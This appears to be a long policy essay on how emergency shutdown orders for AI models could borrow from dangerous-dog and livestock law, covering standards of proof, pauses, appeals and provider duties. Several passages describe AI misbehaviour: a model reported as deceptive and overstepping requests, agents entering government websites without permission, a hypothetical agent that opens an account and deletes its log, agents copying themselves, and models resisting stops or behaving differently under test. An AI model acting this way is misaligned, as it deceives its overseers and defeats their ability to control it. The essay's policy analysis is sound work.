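Disputes like this one involve two possible mistakes, stopping a safe model and leaving a dangerous one running. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a model that turns out to be safe. Let *H* be the harm that an authority avoids by stopping a dangerous one, after subtracting the cost of the stop. If the probability of danger is *p*, stopping the model is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

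*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose stopping a dangerous model prevents 20 units of harm. If briefly pausing a safe model would do 1 unit of harm, a pause is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If permanently withdrawing a safe model would do 10 units, the probability must be above 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. A preponderance standard, which sets the threshold at 50%, makes sense when a wrongful stop is about as bad as a missed danger. A standard of 95%, one way to quantify proof beyond reasonable doubt, would suit a case in which the wrongful stop is 19 times worse.

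The threshold also helps with imperfect tests. Suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, a flagged model has only about a 6.5% chance of being dangerous, for the same reason that a positive test proved so little about an alpaca with no symptoms. In this example, that chance is high enough to justify the short pause but far too low to justify the withdrawal.

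The formula leaves open who estimates its numbers, and the people best placed to do so have reasons to get them wrong. A provider gains by exaggerating *C*. An official who would be blamed for a disaster is likely to exaggerate *H*. If *H* is a million times *C*, a one-in-a-million suspicion is enough to justify a stop, and almost any powerful model would meet that threshold. Legislators could limit the problem by fixing in advance which harms count and how serious they must be, and an independent court could check the estimate of *p*.

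Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public (*C* in the formula). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (*H*). The court would therefore have to weigh *C* but could overlook *H*. The high threshold for the trigger partly meets this objection, because the government would already have shown a risk of enormous harm, but a fair rule would mention both harms. Anthropic has promised to revise other parts of the draft.

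*H* also includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. If attackers can switch to an equally capable model, or already have a copy of the weights, *H* may be close to zero even though the model is dangerous. The same applies if a new safeguard would remove most of the danger with far less disruption than a stop. At a threshold of 5%, as many as 19 out of 20 pauses could affect safe models. That may be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but only if the pauses are short.

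### Which thresholds should carry over

A law can avoid much of the trouble by treating the facts and the danger separately. An agency might prove that a model writes working attack code and that its safeguards fail, without proving that an attack is more likely than not. Washington's courts made a similar distinction when they required King County to prove both what the dog Maxine had done and why the county needed to remove her. No legislature has adopted the following scale for AI, and applying animal law this way is an inference.

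| Measure | Proof of the facts | Danger that the facts must show | Closest animal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand records or test the model | Reasonable suspicion, which a specific tip can supply | Serious harm is possible | Quarantining and sampling the ostriches |
| Pause the model or narrow its use | Probable cause, based on a near miss or a repeatable test | A small chance of very serious harm | Seizing a dog before a hearing |
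| Withdraw the model | Preponderance | A significant threat that narrower measures would not contain | California's test for killing a vicious dog |
| Delete the weights | Clear and convincing evidence | A significant threat even if the provider keeps the weights in secure storage | The standard in New York and Ohio |

California's two-part test is the most useful of these rules because it requires officials to prove what happened and then justify the remedy. Virginia's standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt would protect providers too much when a single mistake could kill many people. Canada's policy of ordering a cull after one positive result should not be applied to AI either, because a second laboratory can often repeat an AI test within days and a paused model does not spread harm in the meantime.

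## Interim restraint, appeals and keeper duties: what should carry over

A court or hearing officer decides most dog cases, but in the livestock cases and nearly all the AI cases, the authority that suspects the danger also gives the order.

| Case | Who decides | Meanwhile | Challenge | Duties | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English dangerous-dog cases | A court | Police may hold the dog, with no time limit | Fresh appeal, and nobody may kill the dog until it ends | Muzzle, lead, sometimes neutering | Control or death |
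| English banned types | A court | Police may hold the dog or send it home under conditions | The same | Neutering, microchip, insurance, muzzle and lead | Exemption while the keeper complies, or death |
| English farmer and a dog attacking livestock | The farmer | Nothing | The dog's owner may sue | The farmer must tell the police within 48 hours | Death |
| California, New York, Ohio and Virginia dog hearings | A court or, in parts of California, a hearing officer | Officials may hold the dog, with an early hearing | Appeal to a court, sometimes afresh | Secure yard, lead, insurance and others, depending on the state | Control or death; in California, possible removal from the list after three years |
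| Florida dog hearing | The local authority | It holds the dog after the worst attacks | Appeal to a court, and nobody may kill the dog meanwhile | Registration, insurance, enclosure, notice of transfer | Control or death |
| British Columbia ostriches | The inspection agency | Quarantine, then official custody | Judicial review, with a separate request for each stay | Report disease, keep quarantine | Cull |
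| Geronimo the alpaca | The minister | Limits on movement | Judicial review | Obey the limits | Slaughter |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | Immediate loss of access | Almost none | Repair the safeguard, report jailbreaks | The Secretary lifted it and may reimpose it |
| EU national order | A market surveillance authority | The ban stands while the Commission reviews objections | National courts | Fix, withdraw or recall the system | No rule for return |
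| European Commission and a model | The Commission | Emergency order with no time limit | EU courts, with a stay only on a three-part test | Supply documents and access, reduce the risk | A binding promise, or withdrawal with no rule for return |
| Cruise | California's DMV | Immediate suspension, but tests with a safety driver continue | Five days to challenge | Meet the DMV's requirements | Return once the DMV is satisfied |
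| ChatGPT in Italy | The authority's president, then its panel | Immediate order | 60 days to go to court | Nine published conditions | Return after OpenAI reported meeting seven |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Homeland Security Secretary | Immediate order | 48 hours to ask the Secretary again, 60 days to go to court | Working switches, incident reports, stored weights | No rule for return |
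| Nonprofits' lawsuit | A judge | Nothing until an injunction | Ordinary appeal | Whatever the injunction requires | The judge may lift the injunction |

As with the standards of proof, applying these animal-law rules to AI is an inference.

### Who decides

Under California's dog law, an agency makes the accusation and a judge decides the case. In June 2026 Lutnick's department did both jobs, stopping Fable 5 and then deciding when it could return.

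A single agency can act within hours, and its technical staff will probably understand a jailbreak better than a judge would. But officials who have stopped a product may not want to admit a mistake, and officials who approved one may be slow to stop it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and in March 2019 it was the last major aviation regulator to ground the plane.

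Perez describes two existing arrangements in American law that fall between these extremes. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Labor Secretary has to ask a federal court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order if going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most 60 days. The second arrangement suits AI better, because a model can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a court filing. An agency should be able to stop a model briefly without a judge's approval, but should need that approval for anything longer.

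Only one agency should have the power to order an emergency shutdown. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because no institution exists to carry out the shutdown. Executive Order 14409 has a similar weakness, since it gives AI security tasks to five American officials and puts none of them in charge.

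Many more people should be able to report a danger. Anyone in New York who sees a dog attack can swear a complaint. After a 2012 fire at a California oil refinery, the state gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. A hospital technician who sees an AI agent misbehave should have a similar right to report it and get an answer. Perez would require the authority to evaluate a system after a credible report from a deployer, and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

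### A two-week pause

Perez wants every emergency order to state its reasons, expire unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and specify what the company must do to resume and who will check. He does not say how long an order should last or what kind of court review should follow, but dog law offers some possible answers.

An agency with probable cause could pause a model, or one use of it, for up to 14 days. A judge would hear the provider within five working days, in line with the prompt hearing required in Barchi's case. The judge could renew the pause for 14 days at a time, up to eight weeks in total. The provider would have to keep the weights and logs, and its engineers could continue working with the model in isolation. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, though New York also sets five days for seized dogs.

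The main argument for this rule is that a pause is reversible. It lets officials act on a worrying report without ending a product on weak evidence, and it gives them time to repeat a test while the records are fresh.

The strongest argument against a two-week pause is that a temporary stop can do permanent damage. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxis. After the 2010 drilling ban, according to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill would have caused some of this damage anyway, and the ban was meant to last six months, not two weeks. But a small AI company could lose its customers in two weeks, so a pause should cover only the use that caused the alarm. If the judge finds at the first hearing that the agency lacked probable cause, the government should pay the provider's direct losses up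 to a limit.

Officials could also turn a short pause into a long one by reissuing it. The judge who had blocked Salazar's first drilling ban held his department in contempt for issuing the second, but an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the injunction covered only the first. A law on AI pauses should therefore forbid a second pause based on the same facts.

Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous too. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed. Air leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town and exploded, and 47 people died. An AI agent stopped mid-task could leave a hospital's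 drug order unsent or a bank's accounts unbalanced. Providers should therefore write down in advance how to hand unfinished tasks back to people, much as chemical plants must have written shutdown procedures.

### Appeals and secret evidence

English law keeps a dog alive until its keeper's appeals end, but does not return the dog to its keeper in the meantime. The same approach would work for AI. Nobody should delete a model's weights during an appeal, because no court could restore them. A pause or withdrawal should stay in force unless the provider persuades a judge to lift it, since a dangerous model could cause serious harm while the court was deciding. The judge should lift it if the provider has a serious case and offers a narrower limit that would contain the danger, such as restricting the model to approved users.

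Appeals need to be fast because providers replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A provider that won its appeal after two years, as long as some English dog owners have waited, would get back a model few people still wanted. Virginia's target of 30 days for a dog appeal is a better guide.

A withdrawal should also be open to a fresh appeal, not just judicial review. Judges don't need to be AI experts to hear one, since judges in New York already weigh the testimony of animal behaviourists, and a court could appoint its own expert to rerun a disputed test. Elected officials, not judges, should decide how much risk the public has to bear, so the court should respect the level of risk that a statute or agency has set. But it should decide for itself whether a jailbreak works, rather than accept the agency's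 word. The court should also consider the model as it is on the day of the hearing, including any repair, which Canadian judges would not do for the ostriches.

Sometimes an agency cannot show the provider its evidence, for instance because it came from a spy. In some deportation cases with this problem, Britain has since 1997 used special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. Once they have seen it, they usually cannot discuss the case with that person, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled, in a case about terrorism suspects, that the government must reveal enough of its allegations for a suspect to answer them.

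American courts have required something similar for companies. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution still entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. Anthropic might have made the same argument in June, though the government would have answered that nobody has a right to export.

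Cleared advocates would probably work better in AI cases than in deportation cases. The secret will often be who found a flaw, and the provider has to know about the flaw itself to repair it. An agency could describe the flaw to a few of the provider's engineers and reveal who found it only to the advocate, who would need help from a cleared technical expert.

### What a provider should have to do

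Two state laws give AI companies duties similar to some of those that a dangerous dog's keeper has. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but many of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

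| Dog keeper's duty | AI equivalent | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosure, muzzle and lead | Limits on who uses the model and how | Large developers must publish safety rules and follow them | The same |
| Registration | Registration of developers and models | None | Large developers file a statement every two years |
| Report of a bite or escape | Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
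| Notice of transfer | Notice that someone else has the model | None | A new statement when a model's ownership changes |
| Insurance | Liability insurance | None | None |

The closest match is registration in New York. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large developer from running a frontier model in the state without a current statement naming its owners and three contacts. But the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file. The state should also require notice whenever another organisation gets a copy of the weights, because a copy can be dangerous even if the model's owner stays the same.

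California and New York both require AI developers to report incidents, but the threshold is too high. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. New York uses the same definition. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. No injury from the attack on Hugging Face is known, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under either law. In Florida, the keeper of a dangerous dog must report it as soon as it gets loose, even if it bites nobody. AI companies should have to report escapes and near misses in the same way, since those would be the usual grounds for a pause.

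Neither state requires a particular limit on access. A large developer chooses its own safeguards and breaks the law if it does not follow them. That is reasonable before anything has gone wrong, but once an agency has proved that a system is dangerous, it should be able to set the limit itself, as a court does when it orders a dog to be muzzled.

Insurance is harder to carry over to AI. An insurer could charge a careless company more and inspect its safeguards, but insurers have little experience with AI disasters and could not pay for the largest ones. The United States makes each nuclear plant's operator buy private insurance and then contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. AI companies could do the same, although a fund would be too small for the worst cases.

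Both laws let the state collect information but give it no power to stop a model. In 2025, a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to make developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the enacted list of disclosures omits this. A company should have to show that its shutdown mechanism works before anyone needs to use it.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

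A provider can restrain a model without an order. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them.

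OpenAI did not have to meet a standard of proof or wait for a hearing, and no customer lost a product. An official would have found it harder to act, because the model had not been on sale and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes behaviour in structured tests. The law should encourage this kind of restraint. If a provider reports a problem and voluntarily limits the model, the agency could agree not to seek an order, much as a Virginia court can dismiss a dangerous-dog case when the keeper meets the court's conditions.

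But a voluntary decision has no fixed terms. Ray writes that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026) calls it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The CBS News headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, fits either account. OpenAI set the standard, judged the model against it, and could have changed its mind. Such decisions can also stay secret. Perez notes that Anthropic revealed only in August 2026 that it had rolled back one model's training in February and frozen part of its training work in April.

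People in control of a system often carry on even when they have a duty to stop. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. OpenAI also had outside reasons not to release its model. According to Beaumont, it had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model.

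### How an order should end

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the type before it knew the cause, allowing only aircraft already in the air to finish their flights. Investigators later focused on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA lifted the ban 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. Boeing had changed the software, and pilots had to complete new training. The FAA also listed the repairs that airlines had to make to each aircraft "before further flight". It had handled the Boeing 787 the same way in 2013, when two batteries failed and airlines had to modify the battery system. Perez points out that both aircraft could return to service once the risk was gone, even if the accident investigation was unfinished.

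AI orders should copy this link between a specified repair and a return to service. The DMV's unpublished terms for Cruise and Lutnick's freedom to reimpose his controls are much worse for a provider, which cannot plan a repair without knowing what will satisfy the official. An AI order should also have an expiry date, which the FAA's order lacked.

Repairing a model is less certain than repairing an aircraft. Engineers could find the fault in MCAS and rewrite it, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can trace a fault to a particular one. A provider usually adds a safeguard or trains the model further, then tests whether the bad behaviour has become rare. The order should therefore specify the test and the pass mark in advance, and people from outside the company should run the test. Because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, the agency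 should also monitor it after its return. California's three years on the list serve this purpose for a dog, though a year is probably long enough for a model.

Often a repair can make the stop unnecessary. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over a steering feature, but it left them all on the road and sent them a software update that added warnings and restrictions.

### Perez's proposals

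These procedures depend on someone being able to stop the system and on officials being able to find out what it has done. Perez's main proposals are meant to ensure both.

He would require every company that controls part of an AI agent's operation, such as the model's provider, the deployer or the owner of the servers, to be able to stop that part. The companies would also have to agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into service. Voluntary cooperation has worked only up to a point. When the Conficker worm infected computers worldwide from 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a group to contain it, but one participant said the group could not force anyone to do anything, because they would quit.

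One objection is that attackers could use the switches. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez answers that every stop command should require authentication and that the agent should not be able to reach the mechanism. These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it. The duty is still worth having, because a provider is worse off with no way to stop its model than with a switch it has to protect.

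Perez discusses a bolder version, in which chips would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission to run. An agent could not simply outlast such a system, but whoever renewed the permissions would have power over every user of the chips, and an administrative mistake could shut down a hospital. No one should be given that much power until ordinary switches have been properly tried.

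Perez would also let an agency give emergency orders to infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers and the services that carry an agent's requests, when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also argues that authorities may need an emergency shutdown power. It considers a shutdown fairly simple while systems stay in data centres, but warns of a worse case, with many copies running on home computers or a network of hacked machines. An order to a cloud company would do little to stop those copies.

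Critics of the June order could fairly object that this power would let officials switch off far more than one company's model, because a cloud provider's servers also run hospitals' records and shops' payments. Perez would require each order to identify the activity and limit disruption to others. The agency should also have to try the model's provider first, unless that provider cannot or will not act. With that condition, the power is justified because it is the only quick way to stop an agent that has copied itself to rented servers.

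Perez's third proposal is a legal right to evidence. Deployers would get the provider's test records and report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time. Outside evaluators could inspect models and demand answers from the authority. Providers will object that this spreads trade secrets and working attacks among more people who might leak them. Somebody would also have to check that the evaluators were competent and independent, a problem Perez leaves open. Connecticut will try a small version from 2027 to 2030, approving up to five organisations to verify AI models, but companies can decline to take part. It would be sensible to start by giving the agency and a few approved evaluators full access, and deployers only what they need to run their own systems safely.

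Some attempts to stop an AI system will still fail, so Perez would delay certain actions by AI agents, such as large payments, to give a person time to cancel them. Perez would also ensure that hospitals, banks and utilities can provide a minimum service without AI. Both measures cost money every day, though they may never be needed. That expense is reasonable for a water company, but delaying every small payment would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

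### From the first alarm to return or retirement

Suppose a company sells a model called Juniper as a chatbot and as an agent that does office work. On Monday 6 March 2028, a hospital technician finds that the Juniper agent has opened an account for itself on a payroll company's system and deleted the log entry. The hospital stops using the agent and tells the company and the AI agency the same day. The hospital's report is specific enough for reasonable suspicion, so on Tuesday the agency demands the company's records.

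By Friday 10 March, the records show the same behaviour at three other customers, and a second team has reproduced it in 6 of 200 test runs. The agency now has probable cause. It pauses the agent until 24 March but leaves the chatbot running, because the chatbot cannot open accounts. In its order, the agency gives its reasons and tells the company to return unfinished tasks to customers within a day and preserve the weights and logs. Before the agent can return, an outside team must run it 3,000 times on tasks taken from real offices without catching it opening an account or hiding what it has done. A clean result would give 95% confidence that it does either in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

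A judge hears both sides on Friday 17 March. The company argues that the accounts did no harm. The judge accepts this but keeps the pause, because an agent that hides something trivial in a hospital might also hide something lethal. Part of the agency's evidence came from a foreign intelligence service, so an advocate and an engineer, both with security clearance, answer it for the company in private. By 24 March the company has built a repair but has no test results, and the judge renews the pause until 7 April.

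If the repaired agent passes, it returns on 7 April, four weeks after the pause began. For the next year the company must report any repetition within 24 hours, carry insurance, and tell the agency who holds copies of the weights. If nothing else happens, these conditions end on 7 April 2029.

If the agent fails, the judge can renew the pause until 5 May at the latest. Before then, the agency must either let the agent return or prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, what the agent did and that it remains a significant threat that narrower limits would not contain. Suppose the judge orders the agent's withdrawal on 3 May. The company appeals, and by 2 June another court hears the evidence afresh, including the results of any new repair. If the company loses again, it retires the agent, while the chatbot continues to use the same weights. To have the weights deleted, the agency would need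 to bring a separate case and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that Juniper was a significant threat even in secure storage. The company would not have to delete anything until its last appeal had ended.

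## Where the comparison with animals fails

Scholars have compared robots with animals since at least 2009, mostly to decide who should pay when a machine hurts someone. Animal law is a worse guide to whether an official may stop the machine, because AI models differ from animals in several ways.

### Who pays and who may order a stop

English common law held the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, strictly liable for the harm it did, even if the keeper was not at fault. Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* explains that the law presumed the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. The keeper of a tame animal, such as a spaniel, was strictly liable only if the victim proved that the keeper knew of its vicious tendency.

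Much of the scholarship is about which liability rule suits AI. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009) chose the rule for tame animals. They proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for its "negligent supervision" (quoted by the legal scholar John Danaher in *Are robots like animals?*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). In 2010 the same group compared dangerous robots with dangerous dogs and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate. Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, also favours the rules for animals, particularly dogs, partly because businesses could then foresee what they might owe.

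Others prefer to compare AI with a tiger. Anat Lior said in Insurance Business's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that whoever uses AI should pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, though she admits this view is now unpopular. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law modelled on England's Animals Act 1971, with strict liability for releasing an agent that has known criminal tendencies or lacks safeguards. It adds, however, that a user can hardly know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only at random. A third comparison, in UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), is with Rylands v Fletcher, the Victorian case in which a mill owner had to pay after his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine.

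Kate Darling of MIT wants people to remain responsible for what robots do. In an interview, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (Selinger, 2021), she said that blaming a runaway robot was as absurd as blaming a tiger that a careless zookeeper had let escape. Her book *The New Breed* (2021) describes fifteenth-century courts that tried animals and appointed lawyers for them. According to InsideHook, she worries that proposals to hold robots accountable for crimes revive that thinking.

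Under strict liability, a dog's owner, or often an insurer, pays after an injury, and the dog may stay at home. A shutdown order takes effect before anyone knows whether it was needed, and it affects people who did nothing wrong. Strict liability lets a court make a company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. It cannot serve as a standard for shutdown orders, because an official has to foresee a danger before stopping a model to prevent it.

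In *Python Hunting* (2025), Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-driven robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners released into the Florida Everglades. They would license and tag each risky robot, require kill switches in some, and consider paying hunters a bounty for abandoned ones. An agency, perhaps subject to review by a judge, would decide which robots, or whole "species" of robot, could be hunted. The agency could test whether an owner had lost control by telling the owner to give the robot an instruction and seeing whether the robot obeyed. Stone and Stone propose no statutory text, so the amount of evidence the agency would need is unsettled.

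### An order cannot reach every copy

Police can contain the danger a dog poses by putting it in a kennel, but shutting down an AI model in one place can leave it running in thousands of others, each with its own copy of the weights.

The comparison fails most clearly for open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies make the best ones. One of them, Moonshot, published the weights of the first model in its Kimi K2 series in July 2025. A later model in the series, Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5 when Anthropic tested it. If American officials wanted to stop a model in this series after Moonshot had published it, they could order Hugging Face to remove the files and American cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. But Moonshot could ignore the officials, and so could foreign hosts and everyone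 who had already downloaded the weights.

The order would still have some effect, because most people use the first Kimi K2 through a host. The model has about a trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary home computer. But a foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal gang could run its own copy, and these users worry officials most.

The rule that officials may wait for the first sign of trouble suits a hosted model, which can be paused after a near miss. Once a model's weights are published, however, copying can't be prevented, so any required safety test has to happen before publication. The requirement should be narrow, because researchers and small companies benefit from models they can study and adapt without permission.

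England could ban XL Bullies that already lived in people's homes because a large dog is hard to hide. Officials could hardly enforce a ban on possessing a model file without searching everyone's computers. People can also retrain an open model, strip out its safeguards and rename it, and the result has no equivalent of a dog's microchip to identify it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the law might eventually require anyone who deploys a capable agent to do so through a legal entity called an A-corp, to prevent anonymous releases. Honest companies would probably comply, but someone who wanted an agent to steal money would not.

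Officials may sometimes find nobody to receive a shutdown order. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| Animal | Clear owner? | Danger | Weinstock's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | An Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour |
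| Pit bull | Yes | High | Armed forces use an AI system |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock expects chains of agents with so many layers that nobody can trace a harm to a person. He also describes agents that somebody set running and forgot, which he likens to stray dogs. Both are serious problems for a victim who wants to sue, but they matter less for a shutdown order, which can go to whoever owns the servers running the agent.

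An agent that keeps copying itself to new servers would be much harder to stop. Florida has for years paid people to hunt pythons, and Stone and Stone think the state is losing, even though pythons breed far more slowly than an agent could copy itself.

### Other people depend on the model

A destruction order usually deprives one household of its dog. Fable 5 was part of a service that, according to Perez, hundreds of millions of people used. Suppose 50 million people each save ten minutes a day with a model and value their time at $15 an hour. A 14-day pause would cost them $1.75 billion if they had no alternative. Most would soon switch to a competitor, so the real loss would be much smaller, though a hospital that had built its record-keeping around the model could not switch so quickly.

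Dog law gives the keeper a hearing because the keeper has the most to lose. With a model, the customers together may lose more than the provider, and the provider may not strongly oppose a pause on their behalf. OpenAI accepted the delay to GPT-5.6 in June even though its chief executive disliked the process. A judge reviewing a pause should therefore let deployers explain in writing what they would lose. The judge should also be able to let a hospital keep using the model briefly if its staff check every answer.

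A dangerous model can also stay in use because people depend on it. Officials will hesitate longer to shut down a model that half the country's hospitals use than one used by a few thousand hobbyists, even if the evidence against both is the same. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring essential services to keep a second provider's model ready.

### Undoing a mistake

Dempsey the pit bull spent more than three years in kennels, time that no court could give back. A model's stored weights, by contrast, do not age, so a provider that also keeps the surrounding software, including the safeguards and the model's standing instructions, can bring the model back years later almost exactly as it was.

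Copying also makes better evidence possible. Engineers can test a stored copy of a model on the same task thousands of times, starting from the same state each time, while every public copy is off. A dog can't be tested with thousands of strangers, and months in a kennel may change its temperament. The results from a model need some caution, since it may recognise a test and behave differently, but officials who want to withdraw a model permanently have less excuse than a dog warden for relying on a single incident.

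A dog is still the same dog after obedience classes, but a retrained model is partly a new thing. Incidents and test results from before the retraining are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave. A provider could exploit this by making a small change, renaming the model and claiming that the shutdown order no longer applied. An order should therefore cover every model trained from the same weights until the provider shows that the fault has gone. The provider should also repeat the tests after each major update, because later training can undo a repair.

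### What the provider knows

A keeper usually knows a dog better than officials do, but a warden can look at the bite and a vet can examine the dog. By contrast, an authority often cannot find out what an AI agent did without the provider's logs.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued against the animal comparison in a 2018 paper, on the grounds that people fully understand a robot's circuits and write its software, whereas an animal's owner can only train what nature provides. Danaher replied that engineers rely on parts they did not make and that some software is opaque even to its designers. Both sides are partly right about language models, since a provider can usually see what its model did but often cannot explain why.

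The burden of proof should work differently for AI systems. Pierce County lost its case against the dog Blizzard because nobody had seen how the fight began. That was fair, because Blizzard's keeper had no record of it either. Under the same rule, an AI provider could defeat an order by keeping poor logs. If the law requires a provider to keep certain records and the provider cannot produce them, a court should be free to infer that the missing records would have supported the authority's case.

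A capable model may also resist or evade a stop, so the means of stopping it should work without its cooperation.

### Officials with a stake, and users abroad

A dog warden rarely has a stake in the dog, but governments have a stake in AI. They buy AI models, rely on them for defence and often want their own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. By June 2026 the US government had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use and had a contract with its rival OpenAI. An official deciding whether to shut down either company's system might be too harsh with one and too lenient with the other, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

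Courts trust livestock inspectors partly for their expertise and partly because they have nothing to gain from killing a healthy flock. The second reason does not apply when a government buys from the AI provider or backs its competitor. Courts should therefore defer less to officials in AI cases, and a department that buys models from the provider or its rivals should not order the shutdown.

Whoever reports a problem may also have an interest in the outcome. Amazon, whose report led to the suspension of Fable 5, invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. In New York, anyone who complains about a dog has to swear to the complaint before a judge. A company that reports another company's model should similarly have to sign a statement, disclose its interests and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

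An order about a dog seldom matters to anyone abroad. An American order against a large model can cut off users everywhere, as the June ban on foreign users did, and neither they nor their governments have any say. The officials who give the order will think first of their own citizens and may never consider a clinic in Nairobi that uses the model. Countries already share standards for regaining disease-free status in livestock, and AI regulators could likewise agree to share the reasons for an order and accept one another's tests. They would probably find this harder than vets do, because the details of a jailbreak are more dangerous to share and governments compete much more fiercely over AI than over livestock.

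### Whether a model's interests could matter

The law protects a dog from cruelty even while a court is deciding whether to have it killed. Some people think AI models may deserve a little of the same concern. When Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its retired models, one reason it gave was that models might have morally relevant interests. Its other reasons included the value of old models to researchers and to users who are fond of them. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, though it did not promise to act on these.

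Johnson and Verdicchio think that robots do not suffer and that talk of their suffering can only be a metaphor. Danaher objects that nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence available. He argues that if a robot behaved like an animal with feelings, people should treat it like one. His test works less well for a language model than for a dog because the model, unlike the dog, learns from an enormous amount of writing about human feelings. It could therefore describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any.

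If models had interests, even a kill switch might be questionable. Danaher points out that dog owners do not have to implant electrodes in their pets' brains and carry a remote control, although the neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull this way. Danaher thinks the main reason is that people would consider it cruel. Legislators who require a kill switch in every large model assume that no such objection applies to AI.

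Stone and Stone accept that assumption. They consider whether society might have to keep a conscious machine in captivity until its "natural death", and advise against that path. They argue that a machine should not gain the special status of people and intelligent animals just because it can mimic or exceed human intelligence. They are right that intelligence alone proves little about feeling, but their argument would not help much if there were good evidence that a machine did feel.

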